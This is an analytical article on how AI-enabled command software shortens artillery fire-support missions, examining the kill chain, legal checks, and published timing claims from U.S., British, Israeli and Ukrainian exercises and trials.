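# AI and the speed of fire support: from 40–50 minutes to one to seven minutes

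## What happens between a request for fire and the shot

Fire support is the use of artillery, rockets, mortars, drones or aircraft to help troops by striking targets. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011) also includes naval guns and missiles. The soldiers who need fire support usually cannot deliver it themselves, so one of them sends a request and a crew elsewhere, often many kilometers away, fires. Armies that have added artificial intelligence to their command software say the time between the request and the shot has fallen from 40–50 minutes to between one and seven.

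An artillery gun gives away its position when it fires, so its crew moves off as soon as it can. *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression* (Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues, 2026) advises crews under drone observation to stay at a firing position for less than 60 to 90 seconds. To hit such a crew, the enemy must find it, decide to fire and land a shell on it before it drives away. Speed also matters when the target stays put. A machine gun that has pinned down a platoon may not move for an hour, but the platoon takes casualties until the shells arrive.

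### An ordinary fire mission

A fire mission done by hand needs a map, a radio and people in at least three places. A forward observer who can see the target requests fire, a fire direction center does the calculations, and a third unit fires the guns. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, describes them as the eyes, the brain and the muscle of the system.

The observer first works out the target's direction and distance. Artillery soldiers measure direction in mils, 6,400 to the circle, because one mil corresponds to one meter sideways for every 1,000 meters of range. A compass reading is good to within 50 mils, so an observer who takes one on trucks 2,000 meters away may place them 100 meters too far to one side. There may also be an error in the distance, which is normally harder to judge than the direction.

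The observer then sends the call for fire, the request that starts the mission, in three short transmissions. The first gives the observer's call sign and the type of mission, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target (for instance, five trucks refueling in the open) and how to attack it. The fire direction center reads each one back, and if the observer made a mistake, the observer repeats the whole transmission. Other people decide whether and how to meet the request.

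The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an analysis by the artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha, sets out the usual order. A sensor or observer detects a target, and the fires cell, the headquarters staff section that manages fire support, validates it. This means checking that the target is what the report claims, that it fits the commander's guidance, and that the rules allow an attack on it. The fire direction center then refines the firing solution, and the guns shoot.

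The staff also has to deconflict the shot, which means checking that the shell or rocket will not hit friendly troops or aircraft on its way. A shell fired at long range climbs through air that helicopters, jets and drones are also using. The fires cell has to clear the shot with the people who control that airspace, and they may ask for a delay or a different trajectory. The U.S. Army's *When Seconds Count* describes the manual check as a job for several people, slow to coordinate and open to human error. One remedy is to seat everyone together. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin describes one such cell, the Joint Air Ground Integration Center, which combines specialists in fires, targeting, intelligence and airspace.

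The commander, or an officer who holds the commander's authority to fire, must approve the request. According to the Lieber Institute, a unit with good communications and delegated authority can generate and send a fire mission within minutes. It takes much longer if the request has to pass through several headquarters or the network is poor. Ezekannagha names validation and deconfliction as the main limits on speed.

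The fire direction center turns the target's location into settings for the guns, picks the ammunition, and tells the observer which unit will fire and how many rounds. These choices depend heavily on the observer's brief description of the target. In one of the U.S. Marine Corps examples, each of a battalion's 18 guns fires four rounds, putting 72 shells on the target.

When the first round leaves the barrel, the center radios "shot." This round is often fired only to adjust the aim. If the observer is unsure of the target's location, one gun fires one round at a time while the observer corrects it. In the handout's worked example, the target is 2,600 meters from the observer. The first shell lands beyond it, and the observer calls for a drop of 400 meters. The next falls short, so the observer adds 200, then drops 100, then adds 50 and asks all the guns to fire. Each of the four adjusting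 shells adds flight time and a radio exchange, and each gives the people underneath a warning. The Marine Corps accepts these drawbacks because adjustment saves ammunition, but it teaches observers to aim for an accurate first volley. Locating the target more accurately at the start can save more time than using a faster radio.

The mission ends with an assessment. The observer reports what the fire did, such as three trucks destroyed and an estimated 15 casualties, and the staff decides whether to strike again.

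Troops under fire had a shortcut before any software. In the Marine Corps, the observer sends a single transmission with their call sign, the words "immediate suppression" and a location. Unit procedures set the ammunition and the number of rounds in advance. The observer does not describe the target or report damage afterwards. The fire helps only while it is landing, so the troops have to move or shoot back during it.

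### Planned targets, sudden targets and enemy guns

The fire mission is one part of a longer sequence that soldiers call the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the exact coordinates and confirming what the object is, "target" means choosing the weapon, and "engage" means striking the target. The sensor-to-shooter loop is the part of the kill chain from detection until the firing unit has its target data and orders. A more general idea behind both is the OODA loop, a decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American fighter pilot John Boyd made popular. The side that completes the cycle faster acts while its opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already changed.

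How long the early steps take depends first on whether anyone planned the attack. Deliberate targeting covers targets that a staff has studied and approved in advance. The U.S. Army's August 2023 targeting manual, *FM 3-60*, splits these into scheduled targets, which units attack at a set time, and on-call targets, which have a plan but no time yet. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations and need a quick decision. In American joint doctrine, the terms "deliberate" and "dynamic" replaced "planned" and "immediate" in the 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*.

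In practice, deliberate and dynamic targets differ in how much staffs know about them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) applies the same standards of intelligence work to both, but staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it, provided they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The joint targeting cycle, the six-phase process that covers both kinds, has no time limit. It is harder to establish from outside how American units work through a dynamic target minute by minute, because the detailed manual that the services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

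Counterfire, which is fire against the enemy's artillery, can involve deliberate or dynamic targeting. Proactive counterfire aims to hit enemy guns before they shoot. It depends on intelligence about where they are and how they behave, and staffs mostly plan it deliberately. Reactive counterfire is dynamic targeting with very little time to spare. It begins when the enemy has fired and a radar has traced the shells back to their origin. In Ezekannagha's example, a rocket needs about a minute to reach a gun 50 kilometers away. Validation, deconfliction, approval and transmission of the order take another one to two minutes at best, and the gun may leave at any point. The firing side cannot control when the enemy moves and can do little to shorten the rocket's flight, so it has to save time by handling data and orders faster.

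The radar gives a weapon's map position at one moment. It doesn't show what surrounds that point or whether the weapon is still there. Ezekannagha warns that fire based on the raw radar point alone may land in a restricted area or on a position the enemy has left.

### The legal duties and where they enter

The law of armed conflict covers all of these missions, whether a staff prepared them for weeks or a platoon called them in under fire. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but the U.S. Army makes commanders at every level responsible for ensuring that their soldiers follow the law of armed conflict.

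Distinction is the duty to attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would, in the circumstances at the time, bring a definite military advantage. An enemy howitzer meets both conditions, but a farmhouse does not unless, for example, enemy troops are firing from it.

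The proportionality rule forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. The comparison depends on what the attacker expected before the strike, not on how it turned out, and the treaty contains no formula or ratio for it.

The duty of feasible precautions applies before and during an attack. Attackers must do what is practicable to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must warn civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

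Commanders have to do all this with incomplete knowledge. Lawyers generally judge the decision on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, from all sources, not on what came out later. But the commander has to assess that information in good faith, including the parts that count against the attack.

Much of the legal work happens before an observer requests fire. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose approval soldiers may use force. They bind both the observer who makes the request and the officer who grants it, and they can be stricter than the law. The joint force commander issues a no-strike list of objects and entities that forces must not attack because of the law of war, other international law, the rules of engagement or other considerations. A restricted target list contains valid targets with conditions attached, such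 as a ban on daytime strikes or a requirement to use a certain weapon. At the tactical level, the U.S. Army uses no-fire areas, target worksheets and the rules of engagement. Validation, which comes before anyone approves the shot, is the natural point to check a new target against all of these.

According to a national comment in NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), an entry may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so its listing does not prove that an attack would be illegal. In another comment, Italy places positive identification of a dynamic target in the "fix" step, early in the chain and well before the choice of weapon.

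The legal adviser, a military lawyer who advises the commander on whether an attack is lawful, has the clearest role in deliberate targeting. The staff compiles a folder of legal and intelligence material on each target, and under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine a validation board or similar body checks each candidate against the law of war and the rules of engagement. For a dynamic target, the adviser is typically in the operations center or within reach of it, and becomes involved, if at all, around validation and approval. The Marine Corps' chain of observer, fire direction center and guns includes no lawyer, and the people on the radio apply rules that others wrote earlier.

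### Where the clock starts and stops

Because the process has so many steps, a reported time means little unless the reader knows which steps it covers. Havlík and colleagues split the attacks they studied into three intervals, which they estimated from combat video and expert judgment. Detection to identification typically took 15 to 25 seconds, identification to decision 20 to 35, and decision to strike 30 to 50. The whole chain took between one and two minutes, but someone who timed only the decision would report 20 to 35 seconds for the same attacks.

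Many published figures cover only a single step. In JNS's *IDF is undergoing a digital transformation*, Colonel Eli Birenbaum says Israeli ground troops used to need tens of minutes to pass a target to the air force and now need seconds, not counting the bomb's flight. The Pennsylvania National Guard reports that soldiers with a new targeting system can call for fire in "seconds instead of minutes," but that is only the time to make the request. An officer of the U.S. 4th Infantry Division told The Washington Times (2025) that the time to decide on a strike had dropped "from minutes to, right now, seconds." That decision could once take 20 minutes because staff had to make sure that the airspace, the troops on the ground and the weapon were ready. The largest drop of these, from 743 minutes to under one in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, is for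 a "digital target pass," the handover of target data.

Other measurements cover more of the process. Breaking Defense quoted an American general on a trial that took under 20 seconds from satellite to shots fired, which still excludes the time of flight. An older U.S. Marine Corps manual treats the time between acquiring the target and having an effect on it as the delay that matters. By that standard, the measurement may have to continue past the first impact. According to a Hoover Institution article, attacking a platoon with unguided shells takes 43 rounds and about 30 minutes, while an attack with guided shells takes three rounds. Command software does not change the number of shells that a target needs. Some claims specify no start or end point. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's March 2026 statement that AI can turn processes that take hours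 or even days into seconds, with no indication of which processes he meant.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says manual coordination takes 15 to 20 minutes, "or even longer," from an observer's detection of a target to the opening of fire. That is less than half the starting figure of 40–50 minutes, even though it includes the time between detection and the request. Both numbers could be right if the slower missions went through more headquarters or busier airspace, or waited for a free gun. In that case, part of the drop to one to seven minutes could come from easier missions or delegated authority rather than software.

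The starting point also determines whether the measured time includes the legal checks. If timing starts after the staff has validated a target, it excludes identifying the target and comparing it with the no-strike list, so a shorter time is not evidence that anyone rushed those checks. If timing starts at detection, the time saved may have come from shortening them.

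## How command software shortens each step

The drop from 40–50 minutes to between one and seven is an unverified claim. No primary source for it has surfaced so far in English, French, German or Russian, though one may exist in another language or in a document that is not public. The figure is not yet tied to a named army, system or official, or to any description of what was timed.

The closest published match to the headline figure comes from the U.S. Army. In a July 2026 experiment at Fort Irwin, California, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used a set of programs called the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS) to check shots against air traffic. The Army says this took under 5 minutes, while a well-trained team using the older methods needs more than 45. Those times cover only the airspace check. Validating the target, approving the shot and preparing the guns take additional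 time. Somebody may have turned this result, or an earlier one like it, into a claim about whole missions, but that is a guess.

Other armies' claims have very different starting points, probably because they describe different processes. A former Israeli officer told The Jerusalem Post that passing a target to a tank or an aircraft used to take tens of minutes and a long chain of approvals. Janes quotes a British officer on Asgard, the British Army's AI-assisted targeting network. Before Asgard, the officer said, it "might take hours or even days" to complete what the army calls the digital targeting chain, and now it takes seconds or minutes.

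### The mission as a sum

A simple sum helps to show where software can save time:

total time = detection + validation + deconfliction + approval + firing solution + transmission + time of flight

The firing solution here includes the choice of weapon, and transmission includes every handover of the request from one office to the next. The times in the headline claim run from the request to the shot, so they leave out detection and flight. Adding the steps together also assumes that they happen one after another. If one soldier checks the airspace while another validates the target, only the longer task adds to the total. Software that lets several people work on a request at once therefore saves time even if no single task gets faster.

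In an American division, a target for the howitzers goes through four groups of staff in turn, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025). A strike cell vets the target, mostly by hand. The Joint Air Ground Integration Center manages the airspace and picks the type of weapon. If it picks artillery, a fire control element chooses the unit with the best position and the most ammunition, and a fire direction cell then prepares the shot. At each handover, the request may wait until somebody notices it, reads it and perhaps types it into another system.

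Machine learning is most obviously useful in detection. Image-recognition software scans drone video and satellite pictures and marks what looks like a vehicle or a gun. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says this can save analysts up to 90% of their time. Retired general Joseph Votel, who led U.S. Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that he had too few analysts to process all the information they collected. Without faster detection, then, some targets would have been missed. But software can't bring a satellite overhead sooner, and a counterfire radar can't detect an enemy gun until it fires.

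Two American systems mainly speed up validation. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Lieber Institute, it scores the data with machine learning and fixed rules, ranks possible targets in a queue, and fills in a targeting package for each one. Analysts can start by reviewing the imagery, coordinates and earlier reports instead of searching for them in separate places. Ezekannagha considers Maven well suited to proactive counterfire, which staffs plan ahead.

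*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports the best-known figure about Maven, that the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A smaller staff probably has fewer handovers, but the comparison measures labor saved and does not show how many minutes each target took.

The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station designed by the software company Palantir, works closer to the guns. It takes in data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. A radar that traces a rocket back to the edge of a village supplies little more than the launch point. TITAN can search for other intelligence on the same place, such as a recent image of a launcher, and combine it with the radar point and a confidence rating in a single recommendation. Ezekannagha describes some of this as potential,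 since counterfire cells still rely mainly on the radar.

Neither system can supply intelligence that no sensor has collected. If the last image of the village is six hours old, faster software only delivers that old image sooner. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* makes the general point that models are only as good as the data they can take in and interpret. Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and with TITAN that person may have more to read than coordinates alone.

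Deconfliction is easier to automate because much of it is geometry. Ballistics gives the shell's expected position at every second of its flight. If the software has the aircraft's positions and routes, it can calculate whether any will come too close to the shell. People who coordinate by radio can rarely be so exact, and may have to keep a whole block of airspace clear for several minutes.

The third American system, Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution, or ASTARTE, automates this step. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes it as a way for aircraft, missiles and artillery to operate safely at the same time above a division. ASTARTE combines data from existing command systems into a live picture of the airspace, predicts how aircraft will use it, proposes courses of action and alerts firing units to constraints. RAMS does a similar job, though the Army doesn't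 connect the two in its account of RAMS.

With either program, if the paths of a shell and a helicopter cross, a person still has to choose whether to delay the shot, turn the helicopter or fire on a different trajectory. The calculation depends on knowing where every aircraft is, which is hardest with small drones. The Army lists fully including them in RAMS as a future step.

Approval has been slow for reasons that have little to do with computing. Calibre Defence's *Project Asgard* explains that a request to strike a target beyond the reach of direct fire would normally go up the chain of command to a brigade, division or corps headquarters. There the commander weighs it against other priorities, the senior artillery officer advises on what the weapons can do, and a legal adviser advises on the law. Software can show all of them the request and its evidence at the same time, but it can't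 make their judgements for them or give a junior officer the authority to approve. A commander can delegate that authority with an order, without new software.

There is less time left to save on the firing solution. Soldiers worked it out with charts and protractors until the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) automated the job in the 1990s, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. Some newer work deals with the choice of weapon. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes a trial in which seven teams designed AI tools to help crews find the best available weapon for a target. AFATDS can still cause long delays when it fails. Before a test in September 2025, soldiers spent over two hours troubleshooting it because of how it counts days, according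 to Breaking Defense. Adding up the time for each step leaves out such faults, which delay every mission that arrives before they are fixed.

Transmission depends mostly on radios and networks. The 25th Infantry Division sends fire missions to its guns over private 5G, a mobile network of its own, according to the U.S. Army's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific*. The British Army has tested Anduril's Lattice program, which lets operators watch and task every sensor and weapon from one screen. Forces News' *Shortening the kill chain* reports that Anduril calls this getting rid of the swivel chair, because operators no longer have to turn between screens. All of these systems need a working network, which an enemy will try to jam.

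Sometimes the weapon itself removes a step. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives onto it. Because the sensor and the warhead are one machine, nobody has to coordinate an observer with a gun. Havlík and colleagues count this among the main causes of faster attacks, but it does not come from command software. Time of flight, the last term, depends on distance and speed, so software can reduce it only by finding a closer or faster weapon.

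### How much of this is AI

These savings come from three kinds of software that armies often present together as one AI-enabled system. Machine learning finds patterns learned from examples, such as the shape of a howitzer seen from above. Networking moves data between machines. Automated calculation applies known formulas, as artillery computers have done for decades.

Ballistic calculations and image classifiers go wrong in different ways. A ballistic calculation is reliable if its inputs are right, and another computer can check it. An image classifier can mistake a truck for a rocket launcher even when it is working as designed. A person can therefore leave most of the arithmetic to the machine without giving up any judgment about the target. But someone needs to check the machine's identification of the target, which uses up some of the time the machine saved.

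RAMS, which produced the closest match to the headline figure, appears to rely on networking and calculation. The U.S. Army credits rapid, physics-based analysis of live data and does not mention machine learning. A single exercise can involve all of these. At one in late 2025, soldiers improved networking by connecting the Q-53, a radar that locates enemy guns, directly to the division's network. Machine-learning models at the same exercise compared pictures from before and after a strike to verify the hit, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), a company account. This check happens after impact, so it saves no time on the first shot.

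Reports differ on how ready machine learning is for tasks closer to firing. In August 2025 the Pennsylvania National Guard described a system that highlights targets and recommends firing solutions, which a soldier accepts or rejects. Two months later, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that Army leaders thought the technology for telling artillery crews where to aim was nowhere near good enough. Both reports can be true, because a trial with one unit requires much less than equipping a whole army. The leaders' assessment is also more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since.

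### A 45-minute mission cut to five

The figures in this example are invented. They show how a mission could shrink from 45 minutes to five. They also show how much of each step is human judgment, the time people spend weighing evidence and deciding. The rest of each step is searching, calculating, passing messages and waiting.

| Step | By hand | Of which judgment | With software | Of which judgment |
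| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 4 min | 0 | 30 s | 0 |
| Validation | 8 min | 3 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Deconfliction | 15 min | 0 | 30 s | 0 |
| Approval | 10 min | 2 min | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| Firing solution | 3 min | 0 | 15 s | 0 |
| Transmission | 4 min | 0 | 15 s | 0 |
| Time of flight | 1 min | 0 | 1 min | 0 |
| Total | 45 min | 5 min | 5 min | 2 min 30 s |

In this mission, the time from request to shot, excluding detection and flight, falls from 40 minutes to three and a half. Both figures are within the ranges in the headline claim, so the claim is at least arithmetically possible.

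Of the 40 minutes saved on the whole mission, 37.5 come from work that involves no judgment. Deconfliction accounts for 14.5 of those minutes. Another 8 come from approval, because the request no longer waits for the right officer to become free. Better organization could have saved some of those 8 minutes without software. Machine learning helps mainly with detection and with collecting the evidence for validation, which together save 8.5 minutes, or about a fifth of the total in this example. The share would be different with other figures, but a large drop in the total is not by itself evidence that AI caused it.

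Judgment took 11% of the mission by hand and takes 50% with software, but people have only half as many minutes for it. Armies that cite the larger share and critics who cite the shorter time can therefore both be accurate. In the table, choosing the weapon also counts as calculation, so an approving officer who wants to ask whether a smaller warhead would do has to ask within the same 90 seconds.

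In this example, the machine steps between the request and the shot take one minute, so it matters where in the claimed range of one to seven minutes a mission falls. A seven-minute mission would leave six minutes for judgment, one more than people had when they worked by hand, so the unit may have cut only waiting time. A one-minute mission would leave no time for judgment, so the unit must have cut its checks, made them earlier or used much faster machines than those in the example.

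Ezekannagha's scenario, in which an enemy gun is 50 kilometers away and there are at best one to two minutes between detection and launch, is near the fast end of the range. The five-minute mission in the table would be too slow, because it takes three and a half minutes from detection to launch. If the machine steps still took one minute, people would have between zero and 60 seconds for validation and approval. If software cut the machine steps to ten seconds, they would have between 50 seconds and almost two minutes.

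That scenario is an illustration, not a measurement. Its one to two minutes assume that everything goes well and do not depend on any of the three AI systems. A unit that already works at that pace cannot save 40 minutes, so the headline figure cannot apply to every kind of mission.

### Why the delay moves to approval

Once software has shortened the machine steps, improving it further saves little time. In the table, the machine steps before the rocket's flight, including detection, take 90 seconds in total. Even if these were instantaneous, the mission would still take three and a half minutes. People account for two and a half of those minutes, mostly for approval, so anyone who wants a faster mission will try to shorten the human steps next.

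The delay grows when requests also arrive more often. Suppose one officer approves every mission and spends 90 seconds on each, or 40 an hour. If a staff working by hand sends ten evenly spaced requests an hour, none of them waits. If software raises the number to 50, the officer falls behind by ten every hour. After the first hour, a new request waits about 15 minutes before the officer opens it. A mission that would take five minutes without the wait now takes about 20, even though each step before approval has become faster.

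Published numbers suggest that the pressure is real, but they don't include how long anyone spent on a decision. *Army Speeds AI Warfighting Push as US Troops are in Active Combat* (2026) reports that the 4th Infantry Division dealt with 15 targets in one hour during an exercise, or one every four minutes. The former officer who spoke to The Jerusalem Post said that the Israeli military had 400 new targets on some days, compared with 50 to 100 in a year around 2009. He said that it hit half of the 400 on the same day, and that high-ranking officers independently check that the targets comply with international law. One officer working around the clock would have 3.6 minutes for each of 400 targets. A team would have longer, but the interview does not include the number of officers who share the work.

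In 2026 armies have been adding software agents, which could further increase the number of proposals. Maven ranks targets and prepares material about them, while an agent, usually built around a language model, can take a goal, break it into tasks, query databases, run other programs and produce a finished proposal. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes one such tool and reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of agents. The U.S. Army is also bringing agents into its command systems but wants human judgment to remain primary, according to Warrior Maven's *Army integrates advanced agentic AI into command and control technology*. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, an Israeli official said that some agents were already operating in systems the military has not disclosed.

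An agent shortens the work between validation and approval, when a staff would otherwise compare weapons and draft courses of action. "Within seconds" describes how long the commander waits for the options and excludes the time needed to assess them. An officer who receives three finished options may not learn which others the agent discarded, such as waiting an hour or using a smaller weapon. To find out, the officer would have to redo some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

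David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. An agent that only proposes supports it, but the two become hard to tell apart if the officer approves nearly every proposal and has no time to examine it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics warned of a similar problem at a hearing in Washington in September.

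A commander with a growing queue of requests can assign more officers to approve them, drop the less important targets, or let lower headquarters decide. Extra officers need training and access to the same evidence. A lower headquarters is quicker partly because it may have no legal adviser or view of the wider battle. The remaining option is to spend less time on each request, which can happen without anyone choosing it because it requires no order or extra staff.

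## Times measured in exercises and trials

A trial could measure whether officers spend less time on each request, but American trials since 2020 have mostly measured other things, such as how fast target data reaches a gun, how many targets a division handles in an hour, or how quickly a program writes a plan.

### Scarlet Dragon and Project Convergence

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. In the first, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open on an Army base in North Carolina. They passed the data to a Marine missile system, which hit the tank. According to Army Times, this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, and the corps had cut the time to under a minute by 2024. Both figures come from the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier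 General John Cogbill, speaking at an industry conference. His description of the original exercise, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), covers taking in data, running AI on it to identify potential targets, and passing those to a shooter, but does not mention approval.

The 743 minutes was the AI system's time on its first attempt, not a staff's time working by hand, so the drop shows how much the developers improved a prototype in four years. It is little evidence of how AI compares with the older methods. In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, estimated that AI had shortened decisions that might have taken five hours to one hour and had also improved accuracy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

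Scarlet Dragon's published design is unusual because it includes a legal step. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes exercises that begin with simulations and end with live rounds. Participants find possible targets, filter them down to the lawful ones, rank them and assign them to firing units. Probasco does not report how long the filtering took or how often it went wrong. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Tech Brew reports that in U.S. military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old for this kind of software, but they date from the same year as the claim of passing a target in under a minute.

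The other early result comes from Project Convergence, a series of Army experiments with new weapons and networks. In the autumn of 2020, software detected potential targets in satellite images and sent the data to artillery batteries. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said this took "tens of seconds" instead of the "tens of minutes" of an ordinary call for fire. A person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. If Murray's figure includes that approval, the person had less than a minute or two to decide, and possibly only a few seconds.

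### Ivy Sting and the exercises that followed

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, which has tested a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) since September 2025. The division held five Ivy Sting exercises, one every other month, then a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, in May 2026. In July it took the system to Project Convergence-Capstone 6 in the California desert.

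In Ivy Sting 1, an observer on a hill sent a digital mission, and one gun fired one round. In November, Ivy Sting 2 added two more guns and a drone with target-recognition software. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said soldiers had spent a week training the software to label the old vehicles they use for target practice as tanks. When it did, the label started a fire mission. The exercise tested whether a detection could travel from a drone to a gun, but it was a weak test of whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor, because the soldiers knew what was on the range and had trained the software to label it. According to ExecutiveGov, Ellis said that the software did well on single targets and that later tests would try several at once.

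Airspace was also easy to manage. "We own the training area. We own the airspace," Ellis said, and the division left serious deconfliction to the next exercise. According to the same briefing, a platoon of three guns took roughly ten minutes or less to set up and prepare to fire, a time that rarely appears beside the faster ones. Mission times of one to seven minutes apply only when the crew has already done this.

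The division's claim that strike decisions now take seconds comes from Ivy Sting 3 in December. The division met 11 of its 13 main objectives. It missed one of the other two, part of a demanding artillery test, because the new artillery software could not yet calculate some of the missions. The Washington Times reports that the software still took its detailed weather data from a system more than 15 years old, and that one soldier called the result an "admin shoot," meaning an exercise that satisfies a requirement without much tactical realism. Ellis said the code had not been due until January. Failures like this can make published times look better than they should, because a mission the software cannot calculate may have no recorded time, and an average of the completed missions then leaves out the slowest cases.

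Later in the series, simulated jamming cut a squadron off from the division's cloud, according to *4ID Forges the Future of War* (Jackson, 2026). The squadron kept tracking the battle on its own and resumed exchanging data with the division when the jamming stopped. Jackson gives no time for a fire mission during the jamming, when a unit would most need that information.

Marines joined Ivy Sting 5 in March 2026 and shared the flight paths of their rockets digitally with Army and Navy systems. The Marines say this cut deconfliction time by up to 80%, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), a military account. It doesn't give the original time, but an 80% cut would turn a 20-minute check into four minutes and a 45-minute check into nine. The exercise combined live fire with simulated long-range fire, and it is unclear which produced the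 figure.

The best-known result of the series is the division's 15 targets in one hour. Michael Obadal, the Under Secretary of the Army, announced it in March without naming the exercise. He may have meant Ivy Sting 5, which he had visited about two weeks earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Budget Line Consolidation For C2 In FY ‘27*.

Obadal's figure of 15 targets an hour does not show how long each target took. A staff that works on ten targets at once and spends 40 minutes on each also finishes 15 an hour, so the figure is compatible with the old 40-minute mission. To support the headline claim, the Army would have to publish when each request arrived and when the guns fired.

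Ivy Mass could have produced better measurements because two brigades moved across a wide area against a live opposing force while a separate team attacked their networks with jamming and cyber operations. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, list a shorter average time from sensor to decision among the exercise's goals, but they don't report whether the division achieved it.

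Ellis said that processing time in Capstone 6, which involved about 8,900 people and another live opposing force, was "down under four minutes per target," according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. This is one of the few figures from a division-sized exercise that falls within the claimed one to seven minutes, but Ellis did not define "processing." In the July experiment at the same base, the Army's airspace tool, RAMS, took up to five minutes for its check alone. Either the check usually took much less than that, or Ellis's figure leaves some of it out. His figure could also be another rate, since 15 targets an hour works out at four minutes per target.

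Ellis also said that a command post leader had seen the volume of fire increase by 60%. The leader did not know exactly why, but Ellis credited better targeting and use of data. He may be right, but without a comparable exercise using the old system, it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of the extra guns, planning and practice.

Reporters and officers at Capstone 6 described problems that the times don't reflect. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection faults and applications that did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says NGC2 shortens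 the kill chain but gives no time, and it quotes Ellis calling the system "functional but not optimized."

### A drone that calls for fire

Pennsylvania National Guard soldiers can reportedly call for fire in seconds using a system called Project Shrike. The Guard demonstrated it on July 28, 2025, with an infantry battalion, an artillery battalion and the system's developers from Carnegie Mellon University. The software works from a commercial drone's live video, and the operator uses a touchscreen.

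*AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* (Mueller, 2025) gives no measurements of the time saved and no error rate. The saving is plausible because the drone's position data replaces work with a compass, map and protractor. One of the developers said that Shrike still needed full tests with Guard units. The demonstration shows that the system works in front of Guard leaders, but does not yet show how fast or reliable it is.

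### Crews with and without AI

The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) are more informative, although they concern planning strikes and other air operations, not artillery missions. In each trial, software developers spend about two weeks beside military crews in Las Vegas and build tools for one part of the crews' work. The first took place in April 2025. Published results from the second and third cover both speed and quality.

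DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that software produced options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes. The software offered ten options and the human team three. The Pentagon's official account gives a much larger ratio, 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The two accounts may cover different tools or use different ways of counting.

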